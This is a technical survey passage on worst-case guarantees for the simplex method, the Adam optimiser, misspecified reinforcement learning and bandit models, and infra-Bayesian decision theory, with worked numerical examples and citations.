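Other methods for linear programming have polynomial worst-case bounds. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved one for the ellipsoid method, which encloses the best plan in a stretched ball and repeatedly replaces the ball with a smaller one. Its running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of limits and the number of bits needed to write the program down. In practice, however, it has not been able to compete with the simplex method.

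Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the polytope instead of along its edges, also has a polynomial bound. Spielman and Teng judged its variants competitive with the simplex method and occasionally better. A worst-case guarantee is therefore a poor guide to how these three methods compare on ordinary programs. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that all linear-programming software still includes the simplex method.

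### Adding noise to the worst input

In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on average over various kinds of random linear programs. But real linear programs have a structure that random ones lack, so these results did not explain the method's success in practice.

Spielman and Teng proposed *smoothed analysis* as a middle way. An opponent picks any input x, and chance then adds a small error to every number in it. The *smoothed complexity* is the highest expected running time that the opponent can bring about:

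max over x of E[T(x + s‖x‖g)].

Here T is the running time, ‖x‖ measures the size of the numbers in x, g is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and s sets the relative size of the noise. The formula gives the worst-case running time when s = 0 and an average-case running time when s is so large that the noise overwhelms the input.

In a short survey with the same title, Spielman and Teng describe smoothed complexity as the highest peak in a graph of running times after the graph is slightly blurred. Suppose an algorithm's input is a single number, and it finishes almost instantly unless that number falls in a window one millionth wide, where it takes a million seconds. If the opponent aims for the middle of the window and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the input lands inside about 4 times in a million, so the expected time is about 4 seconds. It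 rises to 40 seconds for a standard deviation of 0.01, 400 for 0.001, and the full million with no noise.

Smoothed complexity is therefore a degradation curve, because the bound worsens as s, the assumed size of the noise in the input, shrinks. Spielman and Teng's original bound for the simplex method grew as n^86 · d^55 · s^(−30). Proving a polynomial bound was a breakthrough, but halving the noise multiplied the bound by about a billion.

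Their proof concerns a pivot rule called the shadow vertex rule, which uses the real objective and an auxiliary one. Projecting the polytope onto the plane of the two objectives gives a polygon, its shadow. The rule follows the outline from the corner that is best for the auxiliary objective to the corner that is best for the real one, so it takes no more steps than the shadow has corners. Donald Goldfarb had already constructed programs on which this rule takes exponential time. The theorem shows that adding noise makes such programs easy on average, but it does not cover Dantzig's rule.

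Later proofs flattened the curve. By 2018 the work of several teams had brought the exponent of s from −30 to −2. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang improved it to −3/2 in 2023, and Bach and Huiberts reached −1/2 in 2025 with a bound of

O(s^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · log(n)^(7/4)) steps.

Making the noise a hundred times smaller multiplies the original bound by 10^60, the 2023 bound by 1,000 and the 2025 bound by 10. The latest gain came mainly from choosing the auxiliary objective at random. Earlier proofs fixed both objectives and relied only on the noise in the data to avoid a badly angled shadow.

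Bach and Huiberts also prove a nearly matching lower bound. They construct programs in which, even after noise, any walk between some pairs of corners very probably takes at least √(d/s) steps, up to constant and logarithmic factors. No pivot rule can shorten such a walk, so −1/2 is the best possible exponent of s. But the construction needs about (4/s)^d limits, which is 64 million for three variables and s = 0.01. It does not rule out that the number of steps grows more slowly as s shrinks in programs with far fewer limits.

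The curve grows without bound as s approaches zero, but slowly. With 50 variables, the factor s^(−1/2) reaches 2^50 only when s is about 10^(−30). Spielman and Teng observe that the known bad programs stay bad under noise this small. They also explain that a much flatter curve would be a remarkable result, because an algorithm with smoothed complexity polynomial in log(1/s) instead of 1/s could be converted into one with a polynomial worst-case bound.

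Researchers commonly take these results to mean that the bad linear programs are brittle, in the sense that a small change to one stops it from being a counterexample. In one-way trading, by contrast, the algorithm is brittle, because a small forecast error ruins its good performance.

### Does the noise resemble real programs?

*Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, which Bach and Huiberts wrote with two others, disputes that reading. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the coefficients are nonzero, because each constraint involves only a few of the variables. Smoothed analysis adds noise to the zeros as well, so every constraint ends up involving every variable.

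Bach and colleagues show that disturbing only the non-zero coefficients, an obvious repair, fails for at least one well-known rule. They use a form of the Klee–Minty cube in which each variable must lie between ε times the previous one and 1 minus ε times the previous one. On this cube, Bland's rule, which picks the lowest-numbered variable that gives an improvement, takes exponentially many steps for any ε between 0 and 1/2. The copies of ε need not be equal. If they all start at 1/4, the rule still takes exponentially many steps after small random changes to the non-zero coefficients, whatever the number of dimensions. Whether noise removes a counterexample therefore depends on which numbers it can change as well as on how large it is.

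Real coefficients also depend on one another. A benchmark program called PILOT4 contains a limit with coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819, which look like rough measurements. But changing them independently by as little as 0.1 per cent makes the original solution violate the limit by 150 per cent on average. The coefficients seem to be related in ways that independent noise destroys. The makers of solvers, the programs that carry out the method, advise users to enter data as precisely as possible because careless rounding can slow the solver down. The smoothed bound improves with more noise, which suggests the opposite.

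Bach and colleagues propose an alternative that they call by-the-book analysis. Researchers first study how an algorithm works in real software and what inputs it receives, and only then choose the assumptions for a proof. For the simplex method, the team read source code and manuals and interviewed developers. They found three features that textbook descriptions usually omit:

- Solvers accept answers that overstep a limit by a small tolerance, typically about 10^(−6).
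- Many solvers add small random amounts of their own to the limits or the objective.
- Manuals ask users to choose units that keep the numbers moderate. One recommends keeping the right-hand side of each limit to 10,000 or less, which Greenberg's cube exceeds from the sixth product on.

In their model the solver shifts each limit by a random amount within the tolerance, so the workshop's 25 hours might become 25.0000004. It then solves the altered program with a randomised shadow vertex rule. The expected number of steps is at most proportional to

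d^1.5 · ln(n) · √(M/τ),

apart from a further logarithmic factor. Here τ is the tolerance and M is the mean width, the average extent of the region over all directions. The bound holds for every input and needs no noise in the data. Its randomness comes entirely from the solver, and its price is an answer that may overstep the original limits by up to τ.

The result depends on M being moderate. Greenberg's cube stretches to 5^d along its last axis, so its bound grows exponentially. If the user rescales every quantity to run from 0 to 1, the region fits inside a unit cube, whose mean width is about √(2d/π), and the bound becomes polynomial. Most of the programs the team measured in MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark collection, were narrower than a unit cube of the same dimension. In the older NETLIB collection, 6 of the 58 programs they could measure had mean widths above a million. The team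 suspects that poor scaling explains these large widths but has not confirmed it.

Their model still assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that solvers rarely use, and it draws the noise from a different distribution than real software does. The bound is also far too high. For 1,000 variables, the mean width of a unit cube and a tolerance of 10^(−6), the factor d^1.5 · √(M/τ) alone is about 160 million, whereas the roughly linear growth seen in practice suggests thousands of steps. Taken literally, the bound would also allow a hundredfold change in tolerance to change the running time tenfold, but the team knows of no report of such an effect. The analysis gives a credible reason why scaling and deliberate noise help, but it does not predict how long a solver will take.

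### When an opponent chooses every digit

Goldfarb's linear programs make the simplex method take exponential time under the shadow vertex rule, but with slight random noise in all their coefficients, the expected time is no longer exponential. This is reassuring if the inputs come from noisy measurements, but not if an opponent chooses them exactly, as someone might to tie up a shared server.

Noise that the solver adds itself is a better defence, because the solver adds it after the opponent has chosen the input. Bach and colleagues' bound covers deliberately bad linear programs as long as their mean width and the other quantities in the bound are moderate. But the proof requires the solver's random numbers to be independent of the input, so it doesn't cover an opponent who can predict them, for instance because the solver starts every run from the same seed.

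The server could also run the simplex method and an interior-point method side by side and stop as soon as either finishes. This takes at most about twice as long as the faster method alone, so it keeps most of the simplex method's speed on ordinary programs and has a polynomial time bound on the rest. When the server abandons a slow computation, it loses only the time spent on it, whereas the trader in one-max search cannot undo a refusal.

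## The Adam optimiser and the problem on which it goes wrong

Adam, the default method for training neural networks, can converge to the worst available solution of a very simple problem, whereas a bad input only slows the simplex method down.

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss that measures its errors. Gradient descent moves each parameter downhill by the step size times the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, because using all the data would be too slow.

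One step size rarely suits every parameter. If the slopes are typically 100 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, a step size small enough for the first will barely move the second. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, therefore divided each step by a running estimate of how large recent gradients have been. For a parameter x with current gradient g, the method computes

m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

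x ← x − α·m/(√v + ε).

Here m is a running average of the gradients, known as momentum, and v is a running average of their squares. The step size is α, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The decay settings β1 and β2 lie between 0 and 1 and control how quickly older gradients lose weight in the averages. With β2 = 0.999, v reflects roughly the last thousand gradients, but with β2 = 0.1 it reflects little more than the latest one. Kingma and Ba recommended 0.9 for β1 and 0.999 for β2.

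### The false step in the proof

Kingma and Ba also claimed a worst-case guarantee. In their setting, the algorithm picks a point at each step and only then sees that step's loss function, which can be any convex function with bounded gradients. They claimed that Adam's regret after T steps grows no faster than √T, which would make its average regret per step tend to zero. The theorem required the points to stay within a bounded distance of each other, the step size to shrink as 1/√t, β1 to decay over time, and β1²/√β2 to be less than 1.

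The proof assumed that the effective step size, α/√v, never grows. This is true of gradient descent with a shrinking step size, but in Adam the effective step size can rise when v falls, which happens whenever the latest gradient is smaller than the recent ones. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, identified the mistake and used it to build a counterexample. Their paper first appeared in 2018 and won a best-paper award that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

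In the counterexample, x must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss functions repeat in the order Cx, −x, −x, with C greater than 2. If C = 3, the gradients are 3, −1, −1. The three losses add up to x, so the best fixed choice of x is −1 and the worst is +1.

Suppose there is no momentum (β1 = 0), β2 is 0.1 and ε is negligible. After a few cycles, v settles into a repeating pattern. The table shows how far each method then moves x, in multiples of the step size. The last column shows AMSGrad, the fix that Reddi and colleagues proposed.

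| Gradient | v | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Gradient descent moves towards −1, while Adam drifts to +1 and stays there. The large gradient raises v just before Adam divides by √v, so a gradient of 3 moves x only slightly further than a gradient of −1. √v falls from 2.86 to 1.31 between the first row and the second, so the effective step size more than doubles, contrary to what the proof assumed.

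These figures agree with the general form of the counterexample, which sets β2 = 1/(1 + C²), or 0.1 when C = 3. Reddi and colleagues show that the step after the large gradient is at most 1/√(1 − β2), or 1.054, times the step size. Each of the other two steps is at least 1/√(β2C² + 1 − β2), or 0.745, times the step size. The two steps in the wrong direction therefore always add up to more than the one in the right direction, even allowing for the slight shrinking of the step size within a cycle. The regret is at least 2C − 4 per cycle, which here is 2, or two-thirds per step, however long Adam runs.

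Adam can also fail when the gradients don't repeat in a strict cycle or when β2 is higher. For any fixed settings with β1 < √β2, the same paper constructs a problem with rarer and larger gradients on which Adam's average regret stays above zero, and another in which the gradients arrive at random. In one simulation with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, the gradient was 1,010 once in every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to +1.

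### AMSGrad

AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current v. The effective step size therefore can't grow, which makes the proof's false assumption true. In the example, the largest v reaches 8.21 by the fourth step and stays there. AMSGrad then divides all three gradients by 2.86, so it behaves like gradient descent with a smaller step size and moves to −1.

Reddi and colleagues proved a √T regret bound for AMSGrad, given bounded gradients and a bounded range for x. *On the convergence proof of AMSGrad and a new version* reports a mistake in that proof too and offers several corrections. The proof required β1 to shrink over time, although practitioners keep it constant. Alacaoglu, Malitsky and colleagues removed this requirement in *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020).

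The drawback of this repair is that a single very large gradient permanently shrinks AMSGrad's steps. If a fault in the example produced one gradient of 3,000, √v would jump to about 2,850 and every later AMSGrad step would be about a thousand times smaller. Adam with β2 = 0.1 would recover within about eight steps.

In Reddi and colleagues' experiments, AMSGrad did better than Adam on both training and test data when classifying handwritten digits with logistic regression, a simple convex problem. When they trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, AMSGrad did considerably better than Adam on the training data, and they reported good results on the test data. However, *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Dynamic Bound of Learning Rate* (2019) reports that later comparisons found AMSGrad and Adam performed similarly on unseen data, and that both did worse than stochastic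 gradient descent.

Most practitioners kept using Adam. Developers trained GPT-3 with it, and Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW, a close variant. In 2025 Kingma and Ba's paper received ICLR's Test of Time Award.

### Fitting the settings to the problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that in the counterexample, β1 and β2 are fixed before the problem is chosen, while practitioners usually tune them for a problem they already have.

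For the gradients 3, −1, −1, Adam without momentum drifts towards the worst point when β2 is below about 0.47 and towards the best point, −1, when β2 is above it. At β2 = 0.999, for example, v is nearly constant and the three movements are about −1.57, +0.52 and +0.52, so x ends at −1. The drift changes smoothly with β2, but the final answer jumps at the threshold because even a slight drift eventually carries x to one end of the range.

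Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers much more than this example. They divide the data into n batches and take the total loss f to be the sum of the batch losses. The theorem has four conditions:

- The gradient of each batch loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, for some fixed L, and f has a lower limit.
- At every point, the squared lengths of the batch gradients add up to at most D1 times the squared length of f's gradient, plus D0, for some fixed D0 and D1.
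- The step size shrinks as 1/√k, where k counts passes through the data.
- β1 < √β2 < 1, and β2 is at least a threshold that depends on the problem and rises with n.

If D0 = 0, the smallest expected gradient over the first T passes is at most proportional to log T/√T, so Adam comes arbitrarily close to a critical point, where the slope is zero. For a neural network, this need not be the lowest point. D0 = 0 implies that every batch gradient is zero wherever the total gradient is, which is plausible for a network large enough to fit all its data. If D0 is positive, the bound has an extra term proportional to √D0, and the bounded quantity becomes the smaller of the gradient's length and a multiple of its square. The theorem then guarantees only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of a critical point.

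Reddi and colleagues had already considered tuning the settings to the problem, but they objected that a large model would typically need different settings for each parameter, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive method. Zhang and colleagues' theorem answers this objection, because a single pair of settings works for the whole model.

The extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also covers batches drawn at random with replacement, for which the threshold for β2 is 1 − O((1 − β1^n)/n^5). If the constant in the O term is 1, the theorem requires a β2 within about 10^(−15) of 1 for a problem with n = 1,000 batches, whereas practitioners use values between 0.95 and 0.999. The researchers don't claim that the threshold is the lowest possible. Their theorem shows that safe settings exist for each class of problems, but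 it doesn't explain why the usual settings work.

They also prove that small values of β2 can make Adam diverge when the class of problems is fixed in advance. For n ≥ 3 and D1 ≥ 2n², the class contains a function on which Adam diverges to infinity for a region of settings that grows with n. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) describes the two results together as a phase transition from divergence to convergence.

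The effect was much milder on real data. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of β1 and β2 on each of several tasks. On two standard image datasets, the error was about 1.4 times as high when both values were small as it was with good values, compared with about 70 times as high on an artificial function based on the counterexample.

Since smaller batches mean a larger n, the theory suggests raising β2 when batches are small. Experiments on language models support this. In one set of results that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the best β2 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model was 0.999 with a batch size of 64 and 0.95 with a batch size of 16,384.

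### Newer results

Reddi and colleagues' counterexamples left open whether Adam could be safe if β1 ≥ √β2, or if the gradients had a fixed upper limit. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) shows that neither condition is enough. For every fixed β1 and β2 below 1, it gives a sequence of losses with slopes between 1 and 3 in size on which Adam's average regret does not tend to zero. The slopes again follow the pattern C, −1, −1, but with C only slightly above 2. AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser, fail on similar examples. The construction doesn't extend directly to AMSGrad, which has a longer memory.

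The average regret in these examples can be very small, however. It is two-thirds of the amount by which C exceeds 2. By Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, at the default settings of β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the example works only if C is below about 2.00005, so the average regret is less than 0.00004. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1, C can be 3 and the average regret is about 0.67. No fixed settings are safe on every problem, but for this family of problems the average regret shrinks as β2 approaches 1.

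Heilman and Mohanty also question part of Zhang and colleagues' divergence proof. They note that the functions it uses are discontinuous except in one special case, and that its conditions don't seem to cover every pair of settings. They think these problems can be fixed and suggest a replacement function.

Adam can also miss the minimum of a simple bowl-shaped loss when the data are random. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) shows that in many such cases Adam does not reach the minimum as the number of steps grows, although stochastic gradient descent does. In Heilman and Mohanty's summary, Adam reaches it only if the data distribution is symmetric. With skewed data, a few large gradients may balance many small ones, and Adam gives the large ones too little weight. The same work proves convergence if the batch size also grows without limit and β2 approaches 1.

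*How to Set β1, β2 in Adam* (2025) gives different advice about β2 because it bounds a discounted regret, which weights recent losses more than old ones. If the gradients don't depend on β2, the bound is lowest when β2 = β1², or 0.81 for the usual β1 of 0.9. This doesn't show that 0.81 trains networks better than 0.999, because 0.81 minimises only an upper bound on the regret, and that regret discounts old mistakes.

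Several other convergence proofs published since 2022 use stronger assumptions, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some assume that the gradients are bounded, which rules out the divergence that can occur at small β2. Others make the settings depend on the planned length of training, or give bounds that grow without limit as ε approaches zero.

The 2018 counterexample proved that Kingma and Ba's theorem was false and that a low β2 can send Adam to the worst point of an easy problem, but it did not show that Adam usually fails in practice. The developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. These values satisfy β1 < √β2, so Reddi and colleagues' theorem gives a problem on which they fail, but training these models was evidently not such a problem. The counterexample also did not rule out a guarantee for other adaptive methods or for Adam with settings chosen to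 suit the problem.

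## Reinforcement learning when the model is slightly wrong

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent collects its own data by acting, whereas Adam trains on data that someone else has collected. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and looks for the *policy* that earns the highest total reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state of the world. Because the agent's actions determine what data it sees, an error in its model can keep it from collecting the data that would reveal the error.

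Most problems have too many states for an agent to learn the value of each action separately. Designers often describe every action in every state by d numbers, called features, and assume that an action's value, the total reward to expect after taking it, is a weighted sum of its features. The agent knows the features and has to learn the weights. If the assumption holds exactly and the rewards contain no noise, the agent can try d suitably chosen actions, solve for the weights and calculate the value of every other action.

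In practice the weighted sum only approximates the true value. The *misspecification* e is the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the true value and the best weighted sum. The rewards are the ones the designers want, and only the model of them is wrong.

### A reward hidden among nearly perpendicular directions

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that a small e can make learning exponentially slow. The core of their argument needs only one decision. Suppose there are a million actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. An agent with no other information has to try them one by one, which takes about 500,000 attempts on average.

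Each action now has a list of d features, which defines a direction in d-dimensional space and is scaled to have length 1. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their product, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. At most d directions can all be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular, with products between −e and e, grows exponentially with d. At least k such directions fit whenever d is at least 8·ln(k)/e². For e = 0.1, a million directions fit into about 11,000 dimensions and a trillion into about 22,000. Directions drawn at random have a good chance of working.

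If the weights equal the features of the rewarded action, the weighted sum is 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other, so the model is correct to within 0.1 everywhere. But the features don't depend on which action is rewarded, so they don't help the agent find it. The agent still needs about 500,000 attempts, whereas 11,000 would have been enough with e = 0. As in the counterexamples to Adam, the order of choices matters, because the opponent places the reward after the designer has fixed the features.

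Du and colleagues build the same puzzle into a task with many steps. The agent starts at the top of a binary tree and turns left or right at each level until it reaches one of the final states, only one of which pays. On each level only one state leads to the reward, so weights equal to that state's features again give a good approximation. With H levels, any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9 needs at least on the order of

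min(number of states, 2^H, exp(d·e²/16))

runs through the tree. This holds even if the agent has a complete map of the tree and the approximation is good for every policy, so the difficulty does not come from finding the way around.

The same error would do little harm in supervised learning, where examples are drawn at random. A predictor that predicts 0 for all million actions has a mean squared error of one in a million, but an agent that relies on it misses the entire reward. The agent needs accurate predictions for the best actions, however rare they are.

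Du and colleagues have an even more pessimistic result for agents that learn a policy directly. When the best policy is an exact linear rule that separates good actions from bad ones by a clear margin, learning it can still take on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) runs. An agent that can watch an expert follow that policy needs only polynomially many examples.

### The square root of d

Because random directions work in the construction, Du and colleagues concluded that almost any choice of features makes the tree problem hard. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, instead concluded that the features contain no information about the rewards, since they can be drawn at random without looking at them. Even uninformative features can reach a given accuracy if there are enough of them. The construction needs e√d to be at least √(8·ln k), which is about 10.5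 for a million actions.

If e√d is small, the features must contain information about the rewards. Van Roy and Dong show that when e√d is at most 0.01, an agent can find an action within 1/4 of the best in at most 3d·ln(1 + 1/(d·e²)) trials. At e√d = 0.01, the limit is about 28 trials per feature, however many actions there are.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) quantifies the trade-off between loss and number of trials. Its method tries a small, chosen set of actions, fits the weights by least squares and picks the action with the highest predicted value. The prediction for any action is a weighted combination of the observed rewards. Each observed reward may differ from the linear model by up to e, and in the worst case these errors all shift the prediction in the same direction. A classical theorem on the design of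 experiments, by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, shows how to choose the actions so that the total error is at most e√(2d). The action picked is then within 2e(1 + √(2d)) of the best, after at most 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 trials.

They also adapted the lower bound to a smaller hidden reward. If the reward is L instead of 1, the products between directions can be as large as e/L. For some sets of features, an agent that must always get within L of the best action therefore needs at least

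½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (e/L)²)

trials. The table compares the two results for e = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1. The target loss in the last two rows is 0.02, twice the error of the model.

| | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reachable with few trials, ignoring constants (e√d) | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same with the proved constants | 0.30 | 2.85 |
| Trials that this takes | about 630 | about 89,000 |
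| Trials needed for a loss of 0.02, ignoring constants | about 7 × 10^10 | about 10^1086 |
| The same with the proved constants | 11 | about 10^135 |

With 10,000 features, the upper bound is useless because it is at least 1, and no action can lose more than that. The lower bound implies that a loss as low as 0.02 is unachievable in practice. Getting within 0.1 of the best action takes at least 134,000 trials, and getting within 0.05 takes at least 2.6 × 10^21.

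With 100 features, the formula without its constants gives 70 billion trials, but the proof guarantees only 11. Even 100 actions with exactly perpendicular features would require about 50 trials. The results therefore do not settle whether an agent with 100 features and this much error could do much better than a loss of 0.30.

For a fixed number of features, the method degrades gracefully because its bound on the loss is proportional to e and goes to zero as the model becomes exact. But each additional 0.001 of error adds about 0.03 to the bound with 100 features and about 0.28 with 10,000. Adding features can therefore worsen the bound unless the added features reduce e enough to compensate.

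### Repeated decisions

In a *bandit* problem, an agent chooses among the same actions, or arms, in round after round and receives a noisy reward each time. For n rounds and k arms, Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most of the order of

√(d·n·log(nk)) + e·n·√d·log(n).

Averaged over n rounds, the first term shrinks to zero, as in the √T bounds for low-stakes settings. The second term adds a loss of about e√d in every round, which more experience does not remove. A designer who knows e can eliminate the log(n) factor but not the √d.

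Algorithms that make full use of an exact linear model can do much worse. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows that if an algorithm's regret grows no faster than about d√T on every exactly linear problem with T rounds, then there is a problem in which a single arm departs from the linear model and the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T. To keep regret low on the linear problems, the algorithm must spend little time on arms that the linear model ranks low, so it hardly ever tries one of those arms even if it is the best. This resembles the conflict between consistency and robustness in ski rental. Lattimore and colleagues note that an algorithm can avoid this by testing whether the rewards are linear and abandoning the linear model if they are not, but this works only when the test adds little regret.

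They also show that LinUCB, a standard method that favours actions with uncertain rewards, can fail under misspecification when the available actions change from round to round. Their fix requires the designer to know e in advance.

In tasks with many steps, errors also build up over time. Suppose a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Lattimore and colleagues' bound on the loss is of the order of e√d/(1 − γ)², and they believe the extra factor is unavoidable. With e = 0.01, d = 100 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,000, ignoring constants. The largest possible total reward is 100, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The result also assumes a simulator in which the agent can try any action from any state.

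### When the amplification disappears

An agent can sometimes avoid the factor √d if its data cover the right situations. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) begins with a prediction problem. Suppose the true value is always 0, and a learner must choose between two predictors, A and B. A is off by 0.05 on every case. B is right on 99 per cent of the training cases and off by 0.49 on the other 1 per cent. Their mean squared errors in training are 0.0025 and 0.0024, so ordinary least squares picks B. If the test data then consist entirely of the rare cases, B's mean squared error rises to 0.24, almost a hundred times that of A.

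In general, if cases can be up to C times as common in testing as in training, ordinary least squares can magnify the squared error of the best predictor by a factor of C, even with unlimited data. Amortila and colleagues' alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares each pair of predictors only on cases where they differ substantially. It chooses the predictor f that minimises

max over g of the average of W(x)·[(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²],

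where y is the observed value, and W(x) is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ by at least 3e and 0 otherwise. In the example, e is 0.05, so the method ignores the common cases, where A and B differ by only 0.05. On the rare cases A is clearly better, so the method picks A. With unlimited data its mean squared error is at most 17e², whatever C is.

Amortila and colleagues use this method to learn policies from recorded data. They assume that every situation any candidate policy would reach appears in the data at least 1/C times as often as that policy reaches it. Under this assumption, the method reduces the loss from misspecification from the order of e√C/(1 − γ) to e/(1 − γ). They prove a similar result for agents that collect their own data, if some single distribution would cover all the policies in the same way.

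Neither result contradicts the lower bound. In a tree with a million final states, a policy can go to the same final state on every run, but data spread evenly over the tree include that state only once in a million runs. C is therefore about a million, and the number of samples the method needs is proportional to C. Misspecification no longer magnifies the loss, but the agent still has to search the tree. Amortila and colleagues also say that their method does not appear computationally tractable, because the rule that drops cases makes the optimisation problem jagged and non-convex.

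Other researchers avoid the amplification by assuming more about the features or about where the errors lie:

- If only s of the d weights are nonzero, *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) shows that an agent can reduce the loss to the order of e with about (d/e)^s trials. For d = 10,000 and e = 0.01, that is a million trials for s = 1 and a million million for s = 2. Few nonzero weights help less in tasks with many steps, where *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) finds that errors can still multiply.
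- *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) assumes that the model's error under a policy is at most proportional to how far that policy falls short of the best. The model may then be badly wrong about poor policies, and the regret over T rounds still grows only as √T.
- Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study kernel methods, which in effect use infinitely many features and give most of them little weight. If the features behave like sine waves and matter less at higher frequencies, the amplification grows only logarithmically. With 10,000 effective features whose importance falls as the inverse square of frequency, the factor is about 18 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

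Several popular kernels do not automatically satisfy Maran and Szepesvári's condition on a bounded region, but designers can often satisfy it by using a periodic version of the kernel. For agents that choose their own data, Maran and Szepesvári divide the region into smaller parts and fit a separate model in each. An error in one part then does not affect predictions in the others, and the loss from misspecification falls to about e per round.

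### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these results assume that some weighted sum is nearly right or that the agent's data show where it is wrong. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed as part of Kosoy's alignment research, is a theory of agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world.

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Each hypothesis specifies how likely every observation is, and the usual guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be true. But the world contains the agent and is much larger than it, so no hypothesis that fits inside the agent can describe the world completely. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel call this problem nonrealizability and present their theory, infra-Bayesianism, as a solution.

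Their hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might require every second digit of a sequence to be 0 and allow any distribution at all for the other digits. An agent can learn and use this regularity without having a model of the rest. For a set M, the agent chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over μ in M of E[U | μ, π],

where U is the agent's utility and μ is one of the distributions in M. In words, it maximises expected utility under the least favourable member of the set. This gives a worst-case guarantee. If the true distribution is in M, the agent's expected utility is at least the value of this formula, whichever member is the true one.

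Suppose a lamp will turn red or green, and an agent knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.8. It can take a sure payment of 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the lamp turns red. The bet's expected payoff is only 0.3 in the worst case, so an agent that judges options by their worst case takes the sure payment. A Bayesian agent that considers every probability in the range equally likely values the bet at 0.55 and accepts it.

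If the alternative is instead a bet on green, the two bets are worth at least 0.3 and 0.2. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives exactly a 0.5 probability of winning, whatever the probability of red. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore gain by choosing at random, which never improves a Bayesian agent's expected utility in a fixed decision.

### Keeping to a plan

Sets of distributions cause a difficulty when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black, winning 1 if the bet is correct.

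Before the draw, the better plan is to bet on black, because the agent then wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability exactly 2/3. With a bet on red, the probability of winning could be as low as 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. But if the agent hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution separately, black looks worse, because there may be no black balls, while the probability of red is now at least 1/3. The agent would abandon its plan and bet on red.

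Kosoy and Appel prevent this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution: the probability it gave to what the agent has observed, and the utility the agent expected from the cases that did not occur. If there are no black balls, the two yellow ones contributed 2/3 to the plan's expected utility, so black is still worth 2/3 in the worst case and the agent keeps to its plan. The resulting objects are called infradistributions. As nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* explains, they generalise sets of distributions, which in turn generalise single distributions.

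### Regret against an opponent

An agent usually does not know at the start which of its hypotheses is correct, so the theory also needs regret bounds. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) extends the bandit problem by giving each arm a set of distributions. In each round, the agent picks an arm and an opponent picks a distribution from that arm's set. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. Its regret after T rounds is T·V minus its expected total reward.

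With k unrelated arms, standard algorithms for rewards that an opponent chooses already keep this regret to the order of √(kT·log k), because the arm with the best worst case earns at least V per round on average. With very many arms, the agent has to use connections between them. Kosoy's algorithm for this, IUCB, has one upper bound on regret for the general case and another for when the best arm leads the others by a fixed amount. She also proves lower bounds on how regret must grow with three parameters of the problem.

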